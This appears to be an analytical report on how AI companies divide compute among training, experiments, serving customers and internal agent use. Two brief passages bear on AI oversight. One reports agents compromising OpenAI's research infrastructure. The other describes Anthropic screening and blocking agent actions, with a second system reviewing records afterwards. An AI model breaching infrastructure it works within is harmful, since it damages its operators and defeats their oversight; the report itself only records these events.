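The case for catch-up growth therefore depends on MiniMax, and MiniMax's high share depends mostly on the uncertain cost of Hailuo 02. Under the larger estimate of its research compute, MiniMax spent about $4.60 on experiments for every dollar of final training. Without Hailuo 02, its share is about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

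The share is also a poor test of the argument, because a company that trains on a stronger model's answers may need less compute for its final runs as well as its experiments to reach the same ability. If copying reduces both by the same proportion, the split stays the same however much the company copies. Z.ai spent about 24 times less than OpenAI on experiments and 18 times less on final runs, but these figures don't separate the effect of copying from that of building smaller and weaker models.

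How much copying saves in total is easier to study. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites several cases in which followers caught up quickly:

- A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, with little public information about how it worked.
- Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less training compute.
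- Developers transferred much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to smaller models using about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) of its output. If each of MiniMax's exchanges with Claude ran to 10,000 tokens, MiniMax may have collected 100 billion.

The article's guess from such cases is that training on a leader's output can cut compute several-fold while keeping a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the gap between the leaders and developers like MiniMax and Z.ai. Leaders copy followers too, especially those that publish their models. A follower also needs months to train a new model after seeing what a rival has done, and it still needs trial runs to build its own reinforcement learning, which a rival's answers cannot fully replace. The article takes the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Z.ai as evidence that developers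 who learn from rivals still need experiments.

### Developers that publish their own accounts

Some developers publish the chip-hours they used, so outsiders don't have to guess at utilization, but these accounts differ in how much of the work they include. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training the Chinese company's flagship language model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million.

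DeepSeek says its $5.6 million figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The figure is therefore comparable in scope to Epoch's estimate of roughly $390 million for GPT-4.5's final run, but not to OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies above, a $5.6 million run would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research compute.

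At the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle that publishes its models together with their data and code, final runs used more compute than experiments, the reverse of the pattern at the companies. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity used to develop and train the institute's OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The 813 development runs used 459 megawatt-hours, and the final runs used 913. Final runs took two-thirds of the electricity and about 59% of the chip-hours.

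One reason is that the institute trained small models for a very long time. According to a common rule of thumb, the most efficient use of training compute is about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. The institute trained OLMo 2 7B on 4 trillion. Developers do this because a small model uses less compute each time it runs, which can make up for the extra training. The longer training increases the compute used in the final run, while a trial run can often stop much earlier and still show which recipe is better.

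The institute also spread its development costs over seven released models, most of which have designs close to those of Meta's published Llama models. Starting from a proven design leaves fewer basic questions to settle, which is consistent with the catch-up argument.

Part of the difference arises because Morrison and colleagues count six unreleased models, which the institute trained for internal experiments, as final runs. Denain and Wu would count them as exploration. Moving the models' 84 megawatt-hours to development lowers the final runs' share of electricity from 67% to 60%.

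The share of compute used by final runs in the institute's next generation of models was much closer to the companies' shares. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* that Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, took 8.34 million chip-hours, 18% of them for final runs. That total excludes the generation of synthetic data, which the institute did on a government supercomputer with a different kind of chip. Including that work, final runs used about 16% of the electricity.

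Development's share of compute grew more than Morrison, Smith and Strubell suggest. In the 2025 study, development used half as much electricity as final training, or about a third of the total, but they describe it as about half of total compute. They attribute the increase to a longer pipeline. Each added stage, such as reinforcement learning, needs its own round of experiments. Olmo 3 had at least six rounds, compared with one for a model that only goes through pre-training.

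Their figures for each stage suggest that post-training explains little of the change.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 31.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 2.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.30 million | 7.1% |
| Preference optimization | 0.07 million | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 8.2% |

In mid-training, the model continues training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of text, and in preference optimization it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Excluding the post-training stages, the last three in the table, final runs still took only about 21% of the chip-hours. Most of the change came from experiments on pre-training and on the mixture of data. The longer list of stages cannot explain all of the change, because the institute had tested mid-training recipes for the earlier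 models too.

At a fixed price per chip-hour, a share of chip-hours equals a share of dollars, so Olmo 3's 18% can be compared with the companies' 10% to 23%, as Morrison, Smith and Strubell do. The 18% comes from measured use and needs no assumption about price or utilization. The agreement is partly luck, because the institute counts one project and the companies count everything they book as research.

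The most lopsided reported split is from Kyutai, a Paris laboratory that built Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations in real time. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) draws on Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs and the laboratory's totals for the text model inside Moshi. The whole project took about 3 million chip-hours. Final runs used less than 4%, designing and tuning the model 71%, and debugging and failed runs almost 14%. Ablation studies and safety analyses used another 11%, mostly after Kyutai had finished training the final model.

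Final training took 15.5% of the compute for Moshi's text model, a standard language model. This is close to Olmo 3's share and suggests that much of the gap comes from the novelty of speech models. López-Rauhut and colleagues explain that language-model developers can test ideas on small models and predict how they will work at full size, because years of research have established how results change with scale. Kyutai had much less research to rely on for speech, so it had to run more of its experiments on large models.

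They also argue that other accounts omit part of the exploration. Final training took 31% of the compute counted for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters from 2022, but that count covers only the cluster its developers used for the final run. Established laboratories also build on results from their earlier projects, and it is hard to say where one project ends and the next begins. Kyutai was new and had no earlier projects to draw on, so Moshi's account includes more of what it learned. The Allen Institute could build Olmo 3 on what it had learned from OLMo 2, but Olmo 3's 82% excludes that earlier work.

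Company accounts avoid this problem because they cover all research spending in a period, whichever model it was for. They also include costs that don't appear in a project's logs, such as idle chips and abandoned projects. If the Allen Institute counted its compute the way MiniMax does, its final runs would probably make up an even smaller share.

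## Research compute against serving customers

Companies put research and the cost of serving customers on separate lines of their accounts, so outsiders know more about research's share of a company's compute than about how research compute divides between final training runs and experiments. Research took more than half of compute spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in every period with published figures, and probably at OpenAI too. The exact shares are uncertain because most lines in the accounts mix compute with other costs.

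### Where compute appears in the accounts

Suppose a lawyer whose firm pays for Claude, a student on the free plan and an engineer at Anthropic all ask Claude the same question. The cost of answering the lawyer counts as cost of revenue, and the cost of answering the engineer counts as research and development. Companies often count the cost of answering the student as sales and marketing, because they expect free use to attract paying customers.

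Each line also contains costs other than compute. Cost of revenue includes smaller items such as customer support and payment processing, and research and development includes researchers' salaries and stock compensation, and purchased data. Sales and marketing includes advertising, sales staff and commissions, as well as any cost of serving free users. General and administrative expenses cover lawyers, accountants and management, and include very little compute.

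Companies may also account differently for payments to business partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic counts the fees among its sales, marketing and partnership costs, which rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion in a year, mostly because fees to partners grew by $2.7 billion. OpenAI owes Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, and it may count that payment in cost of revenue instead. Comparing the two companies' cost of revenue could therefore mean comparing Anthropic's inference alone with OpenAI's inference plus a commission.

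Stock pay can also be a large part of an expense line, although it buys no compute. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but an adjusted operating profit of $4.08 billion, which excludes items such as stock pay. The $5.3 billion difference comes from those items, which include a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity and are in the same expense lines as compute.

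### OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025

The audited accounts that Zitron obtained list OpenAI's expenses by line for both years and, for 2025, how much of each line went to Microsoft.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
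| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 | 17.2 |

OpenAI's research and development expense was 2.9 times its cost of revenue in 2024 and 2.6 times in 2025. These ratios overstate research's share of compute because the expense includes the pay of OpenAI's most expensive employees. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are a better guide, because Microsoft sells it computing power and the payments should include few salaries and little stock pay. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* calls Microsoft OpenAI's largest compute supplier and calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue.

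Of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft, 62% was for research and development, 35% for cost of revenue and 3% for sales and marketing. Zitron thinks the research payments most likely cover model training, but they would also include experiments and staff use of models. The $527 million sales and marketing payment could be for free users' inference. If so, it seems low for a company with around a billion users, and OpenAI probably books much of its free inference elsewhere.

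Epoch AI concludes from press reports of OpenAI's finances that the company split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch had projected $9 billion of research compute for 2025, which would be 55% of the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. But OpenAI's accounts show that it paid Microsoft alone $10.6 billion for research, before any payments to other suppliers.

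Stock pay explains only part of the disagreement, because it cannot explain why the payments to Microsoft were also weighted toward research. After those payments, OpenAI's research line still included $8.6 billion for salaries, stock, data and other cloud providers. OpenAI's research costs can therefore be far above Epoch's $9 billion even if Epoch's compute figure is correct.

Revenue sharing widens the gap. A fifth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue is $2.6 billion. That is far more than OpenAI paid Microsoft under sales and marketing, so the full amount, if recorded as an expense, is most likely in cost of revenue. Microsoft's compute for serving would then have cost about $3.4 billion, and research would have taken 73% of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for compute. The effect would be smaller if OpenAI recorded only the payment net of what Microsoft owed it, or if it subtracted the share before reporting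 revenue.

Most plausibly, the figures differ because some of the research money paid for inference. Some research compute, such as staff use and reinforcement learning rollouts, is inference, and an analyst who sorts compute by type of work could count it that way. Moving about $2 billion from research to inference would make the Microsoft payments even. If the cost of revenue includes the full revenue share, it would take about $3.3 billion.

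The leaked bill of $3.77 billion for OpenAI's inference on Microsoft's cloud in 2024 supports this explanation, because it exceeds OpenAI's cost of revenue for that year by $1.12 billion. That excess is slightly more than OpenAI's entire sales and marketing expense, which also covered salespeople and advertising. If the unconfirmed bill is right, OpenAI must have booked some inference as research.

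OpenAI also rented chips from Oracle, CoreWeave and others, which could have changed the split. But even if all of the remaining cost of revenue, about $1.5 billion, went to other companies for inference and Microsoft supplied all the research compute, research would still take 57% of the total. A split of about 60% research and 40% serving therefore fits the accounts better than an even one, provided that inference done for research counts as research.

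### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's stock-market filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (published October 26, 2026), includes a total for compute, which OpenAI's leaked accounts do not. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and its cost of revenue was $2.38 billion. Serving paying customers therefore took at most 27% of the compute bill, and less if cost of revenue included support staff or other expenses.

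The remaining $6.57 billion covers training, experiments, staff use and free access to Claude. Tom's Hardware estimated that free access cost no more than $640 million, leaving at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. The filing does not disclose the split.

The marketing costs in the filing suggest that research's minimum share of compute could be a little higher. Partner fees made up at least $2.7 billion of the $3.2 billion in sales, marketing and partnership costs, which leaves at most about $0.5 billion for advertising, sales staff and free use. If Anthropic includes the cost of free use in this category, research took at least 68% of compute. With no free use, the share would be 73%.

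Comparing Anthropic's expense lines gives research a larger share than comparing compute alone. The corporate finance newsletter article *Anthropic's S-1*, from OnlyCFO, calculates that moving half of research and development into cost of revenue would lower the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue) for the half-year from 85% to 55.5%. This implies a research and development line of about $9.7 billion, four times cost of revenue. Research would be 80% of the two lines combined, compared with 66% to 73% of compute. Between $3.2 billion and $3.8 billion of the research line must have gone to pay, stock, data and other things besides compute.

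OnlyCFO questioned the high margin. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic cannot keep its sales if it stops developing models. Accounting conventions treat that development as research, even though customers pay for its results within months, so reported research spending includes much of the recurring cost of staying in business.

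Research had a smaller share a year earlier. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute, of which $1.02 billion, or 44%, was cost of revenue. Tom's Hardware put free use at no more than $119 million, which leaves at least $1.20 billion, or 51%, for research.

Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI estimated how the company's compute spending for the whole of 2025 was split between research and inference. It counted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training as research compute. It estimated inference at $2.7 billion, based on revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%. That put research at 60% of the $6.8 billion total. Epoch called these numbers somewhat speculative because they came from second-hand reports of company projections.

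The projections were fairly close. A Wall Street Journal report on the filing, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, gives $7.3 billion for compute and $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025. Epoch's compute total was $0.5 billion, or about 7%, too low. If the difference was all research, research took 63% of the year's compute, and if it was all inference, research took 56%. If Epoch's figure of $2.7 billion for inference is right, serving fell to about 34% of compute in the second half of 2025. The filing gives 44% for the half-year before and 27% for the half-year after.

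Serving took a smaller share mainly because it became much cheaper relative to revenue. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold and its cost of revenue only 2.3-fold, so its spending on serving fell from 88 cents to 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Tom's Hardware suggests that a chip shortage also held the cost down. Anthropic reports that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, and the shortage limited how much it could spend on serving them.

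The shortage makes the split partly a management decision. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its compute bill does not follow demand month to month. It assigns this shared capacity wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile. Customers were waiting for capacity in early 2026, so Anthropic could have earned revenue from any chip it kept for research.

### Anthropic's third quarter

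Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to add the third quarter. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, more than in the whole first half and 382% more than a year earlier. The year-over-year increase for the first nine months was 329%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. With the filing's other totals and growth rates, these figures are enough to work out the cost in each quarter.

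| Quarter | Compute, billions of dollars | Revenue, billions of dollars | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.9 | 0.4 | $0.40 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.4 | 0.8 | $0.57 |
| July–September 2025 | 2.0 | 1.4 | $0.68 |
| October–December 2025 | 2.9 | 2.1 | $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | 3.4 | 4.7 | $1.39 |
| April–June 2026 | 5.6 | 11.6 | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | 9.9 | 17.0 | $1.72 |

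Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter of 2026, after rising for more than a year. One reason was that it spent $5 billion, half of its compute bill for the quarter, on short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a statement in the amended filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Another reason was that Anthropic charged customers less. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

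More expensive chips make it harder to compare shares between quarters. If Anthropic assigned every workload the same average price per chip-hour, serving's share of spending would still match its share of chip-hours. If it assigned the expensive capacity to the products whose demand made it necessary, serving's share of spending would be larger than its share of chip-hours. If paid serving had cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, as it did in the first half, it would have taken about a quarter of the third-quarter bill. The true share was probably higher, because Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its reserved capacity.

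### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai report research compute and inference separately in their listing documents, so Epoch AI could take both figures from the companies' own accounts. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, so research made up 79% of the combined spending. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025, so research made up 95%.

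These figures might leave out inference for free users, if the companies booked it as marketing. Besides research compute, inference and staff, Epoch's breakdown includes $86 million of other expenses at MiniMax and $48 million at Z.ai. Even if all of that had paid for free users' inference, research would still take 53% of compute at MiniMax and 76% at Z.ai. The real shares must be well above these minimums, since both companies also had to pay for advertising, offices and much else.

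The high research shares at MiniMax and Z.ai reflect low sales more than unusually heavy research. MiniMax had $53 million of revenue in the period and Z.ai $27 million, but a developer has to pay for a competitive model before it has many customers. Z.ai spent almost seven dollars on research compute for each dollar of revenue and MiniMax almost three, compared with about 40 cents for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

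Both companies publish most of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the developer. The cost of that inference appears in the accounts of whoever runs the model. A low serving share at Z.ai therefore does not mean that few people use its models, and the share would have been higher if Z.ai had sold the same models only through its own service.

### SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

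No public figures show how the other three large American developers divide their compute between research and serving customers. SpaceXAI also rents some of its capacity to rivals. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to SpaceX's AI supercomputers, according to the listing prospectus of SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 860,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's estimate of 615,000 for all of SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects to happen in December 2026, according to its filing.

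The SpaceX computing capacity that Anthropic uses belongs in Anthropic's split, because Anthropic decides whether to train models or serve customers with the chips. Including it in SpaceX's split as well would count the same chips twice. It is unknown how SpaceXAI divides the remaining chips between developing its Grok models and running them for users.

Even the total compute of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is uncertain, and Epoch AI's estimates span wide ranges. Google and Meta publish research and development costs for the whole group, including work on phones, advertising systems and headsets, and their cost of revenue covers much more than AI models. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether research or serving uses more of the laboratories' compute. DeepMind may not divide its compute as OpenAI does, because Google can also offer its models to billions of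 people through its existing products.

### How the ratio moved from 2024 to 2026

Spending on research compute fell relative to spending on serving customers at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.90 on research compute for every dollar of serving, assuming research compute cost $5 billion and serving cost the $2.65 billion in its audited accounts. In 2025 it spent about $1.60, judging by its payments to Microsoft, or about $1.00 on Epoch's reading. Anthropic spent at least $1.05 on research for every dollar of paid and free serving in the first half of 2025, and at least $1.96 a year later.

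Much of the difference comes from serving costs. OpenAI's cost of revenue fell from 72 cents per dollar of revenue in 2024 to 57 cents in 2025, a much smaller drop than Anthropic's. If Anthropic had spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving in the first half of 2026, serving would have cost $9.3 billion, more than its whole compute bill. It would have had to turn customers away or rent more chips, and research would have had a smaller share either way. OpenAI also serves a very large number of free users, while many of Anthropic's customers are businesses that pay for each token.

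The figures cover different periods, however, and no comparable ones exist for OpenAI in 2026. Its revenue and compute have grown quickly since the period covered by the leaked accounts, so it may have moved toward research as Anthropic did. The trend at Anthropic could also reverse as new capacity lets it serve customers it previously had to turn away.

The table shows the estimates as shares of dollars spent on compute. Serving includes free users wherever the sources allow. The ends of each range come from different sources or different assumptions about the accounts.

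| Company | Period | Research share | Serving share | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 65% (57–74%) | About 35% (26–43%) | Moderate: leaked projections for research, leaked audited accounts for serving |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 60% (50–73%) | About 40% (27–50%) | Moderate: leaked audited accounts, but a compute supplier's payments stand in for compute |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% | Good for totals and paid serving; press estimate for free use |
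| Anthropic | 2025 | 56–63% | 37–44% | Moderate: total from the filing, split from reported projections |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% | Good for totals and paid serving; press estimate for free use |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 79% | 21% | Good: listing document, though free use may be missing |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Good: listing document, though free use may be missing |
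| SpaceXAI | Any | Unknown | Unknown | Estimate of total compute only |
| Google DeepMind | Any | Unknown | Unknown | Rough estimate of total compute only |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Any | Unknown | Unknown | Rough estimate of total compute only |

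## Inference used inside the companies

AI companies count some of their inference as research compute. Their models generate text for reinforcement learning, synthetic data, evaluations and monitoring, and for the coding agents that researchers use. Customers never see this text, and companies rarely disclose how much computing power it takes.

Internal inference uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. When a model answers a prompt, the chips process the whole prompt at once and then produce the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Memory speed usually limits how fast they can generate tokens, so much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle. Pre-training avoids this bottleneck because the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in parallel.

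### Reinforcement learning rollouts

A rollout on a programming task can take hundreds of steps. The model writes a command, a container (an isolated software environment) executes it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. A grader then scores the finished attempt. Up to that point, the AI chips do only inference and sometimes wait for the container to finish a test. Rollouts depend heavily on this software. When OpenAI shut down its container service on July 20, 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, its compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

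Rollouts can take most of the chip time while accounting for a minority of the operations. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, and training on it takes about six, because training runs the model forwards and then backwards. If a company trains on every rollout, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If the chips reach 5% utilization while generating and 30% while training, generation needs 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time and training needs 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20, so generation takes two-thirds of the time. With 20% utilization for generation, it would take a third. A company that discards some of its rollouts, or has another model grade them, uses more inference than this.

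Companies record rollouts as research and development. Denain and Wu divide them between final runs and experiments, so their split doesn't count rollouts as inference. Most rollouts may come from trial runs, which count as experiments. At the Allen Institute, final runs accounted for only 8% of the chip-hours used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

### Synthetic data

Generating synthetic data is the most similar of these jobs to serving customers, but no user is waiting for the answers. The company can therefore run the job when customer demand is low and process very large batches, which uses the chips more efficiently than live conversations do. Companies book the cost as research.

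The cost depends mostly on which model writes the text. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites a price index that fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5. At that price, 4 trillion tokens, the amount the Allen Institute trained OLMo 2 7B on, would cost about $4 million. A company's largest model could easily cost 25 times as much per token, or $100 million in total, and filtering out half of the answers would double that.

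### Evaluations and monitoring

Evaluations take more compute as the tests get longer. A multiple-choice question needs one short answer, while a test of whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw may need hours of work, repeated many times to get a reliable success rate. The chips do the same work as in a rollout, but the output isn't used for training. Companies generally count evaluations as research.

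Monitoring has grown with the use of agents. In August 2026, Anthropic screened every action by agents on its main internal platform before they carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That is roughly 21,000 blocked actions in a month. A second system examines records afterwards and flags one or two cases per thousand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

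A monitoring model reads much more than it writes, so it can process most of its input in parallel and should cost less to run than the agent it monitors. Companies do not explain how they book this cost. They probably count monitoring of researchers' agents as research and monitoring of customers' use as cost of revenue.

Anthropic has also published a figure that gives a rough upper limit on the cost of its safety evaluations. In a sample week, July 13–20, 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, which includes alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted work that advanced safety and capabilities equally as capabilities work. The figure excludes tests of ordinary abilities such as coding. If that week was typical and research took two-thirds of Anthropic's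 $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter, safety work cost about $400 million that quarter, roughly Epoch's estimate for the whole GPT-4.5 training run.

### Coding agents at OpenAI

OpenAI published the most detailed figures for agents on September 6, 2026. At the start of the year, its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, which are what outside developers pay to use the models. The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

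OpenAI also compared agents' running time with people's working time. The research organization as a whole used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent runtime, for every workday of human labor. That is 24.8 hours of runtime, or about one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total runtime was still below the humans' total working time.

OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures cover most of these researchers' agent use but leave out the rest of the company, where agents are also common. Nearly 98% of all OpenAI employees use Codex, the company's coding agent, up from about 40% in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. The article notes that every number comes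 from OpenAI, which sells Codex. Across the field, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Runtime measures activity, so an hour an agent spends fixing a bug counts the same as an hour it spends making no progress. In the six months before the report, researchers also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

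The dollar figures cover the tokens that agents read and write, but not the experiments they launch. If an agent uses $50 of tokens to prepare a trial run that costs $10,000 in chip time, the $50 counts as agent use and the $10,000 as experiment compute. According to OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although its available compute had also grown. Agents may therefore direct much more compute than they use themselves.

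### What the agents cost

OpenAI published neither the size of its research organization nor the average spending per researcher, so a total has to start from assumptions:

annual use = number of researchers × average use per day × 365

If 2,000 researchers each used an average of $2,000 worth of agent compute a day at API prices, the total would be about $1.5 billion a year. That is about 3% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. If the daily average applies only to working days, the total falls to about $1 billion.

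The average must be well above the median, because a minority of researchers use agents much more than the rest. dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents* reports the $600 as what the "average" researcher spent, which would make the total far too small. The two published percentiles set a minimum. Out of every 100 researchers, ten use at least $7,000 a day, another forty use at least $600, and the remaining fifty use at least nothing:

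(10 × $7,000 + 40 × $600) ÷ 100 = $940

A likelier average is about $3,800, which the two percentiles imply if use follows a log-normal distribution. Quantities that differ by large factors between people often follow this distribution.

| Average per researcher per day | Basis | Annual use at API prices, 2,000 researchers | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $940 | Lowest average that fits both percentiles | $0.7 billion | 1.4% |
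| $2,000 | Assumption | $1.5 billion | 2.9% |
| $3,800 | Log-normal distribution | $2.8 billion | 5.5% |

In both the lowest and log-normal cases, the top tenth of researchers accounts for about three-quarters of the spending. Halving either the headcount or the average would halve every total in the table.

API prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI because they include a profit margin, so the $600 that Fortune (2026) described as computing costs is too high. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's cost of revenue was 57 cents per dollar in 2025. If the same ratios applied to agent use, usage priced at $1.5 billion would cost OpenAI between $0.2 billion and $0.8 billion, or 0.4% to 1.7% of the 2026 budget. The lower end is probably too low, since internal use may be less efficient than serving customers. A new model's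 software is often not yet optimized, and fewer people share each copy of the model.

When customers are waiting for capacity, as Anthropic's were in early 2026, API prices are the better measure of what a company gives up by using inference itself, because the lost revenue would be close to the list price. But the split of compute depends on chip time, and the company's own cost is a closer measure of that.

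### A doubling every month

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on October 5, 2026 that researchers' agent use at OpenAI, measured at API prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change at some date, so the estimate describes the latest stretch of growth and depends on only a few months of data.

OpenAI's chart shows less steady growth than a monthly doubling. Willison (2026) read the median as about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and still $150 to $165 in early July, then climbing steeply to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that employees gained access in late July to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase was a one-time jump, and later growth could be much slower.

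Higher prices may also explain some of the growth. GPT-5.5, released in April, cost twice as much through the API as GPT-5.4, according to Willison's *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. A researcher who switched to it and used the same number of tokens would have appeared to double her spending. Token prices generally fell over the summer, which would have had the opposite effect if OpenAI's prices fell too.

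Agent runtime grew more slowly than spending in the spring. Vaughan (2026), summarizing an OpenAI paper on Codex, reports that the company's 99th-percentile worker ran agents for a total of 71 hours a day in early June, 88% more than on April 7. At that rate, runtime doubles about every ten weeks. The median researcher's spending roughly tripled over about the same period. These figures compare the heaviest users across the company with a typical researcher, but the gap is consistent with a shift toward agents that use more tokens, or more expensive ones, per hour.

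A few more doublings would make agent use a major part of OpenAI's compute. The table shows what would follow if spending kept doubling every month from its mid-August annual rate of $1.5 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Annual rate at API prices | Cost at 15 cents per dollar | Cost at 57 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Mid-September | $2.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
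| Mid-October | $5.8 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Mid-November | $11.7 billion | $1.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Mid-December | $23.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $13.3 billion |

These are annual rates, and the total for 2026 is much smaller. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers had probably used no more than about $0.2 billion of inference at API prices. Even if the doubling continued until December 31, the full-year total would be about $4 billion at API prices, or 8% of the budget.

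Growth this fast has to slow eventually, because agents need the same chips as training and customers. But companies have a strong reason to keep using more agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speedup to help from AI and confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, according to La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade.

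### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic has published a count of agents instead of a dollar figure. In August 2026, its main internal platform was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents simultaneously, according to The Business Times. Anthropic screened a billion decisions that month, an average of at least one every 80 seconds per agent, so most of the agents cannot have been idle.

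Anthropic's 30,000 agents are far more than OpenAI's figures imply. With 2,000 researchers, a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would keep only about 2,100 agents running around the clock. Anthropic would need about 29,000 researchers to reach 30,000 agents at that ratio. The two companies probably count different things. Anthropic's total includes engineering work outside research, and it may include subagents (helpers that one agent starts to do part of its task) that OpenAI's runtime figure excludes. Anthropic may also use agents much more heavily.

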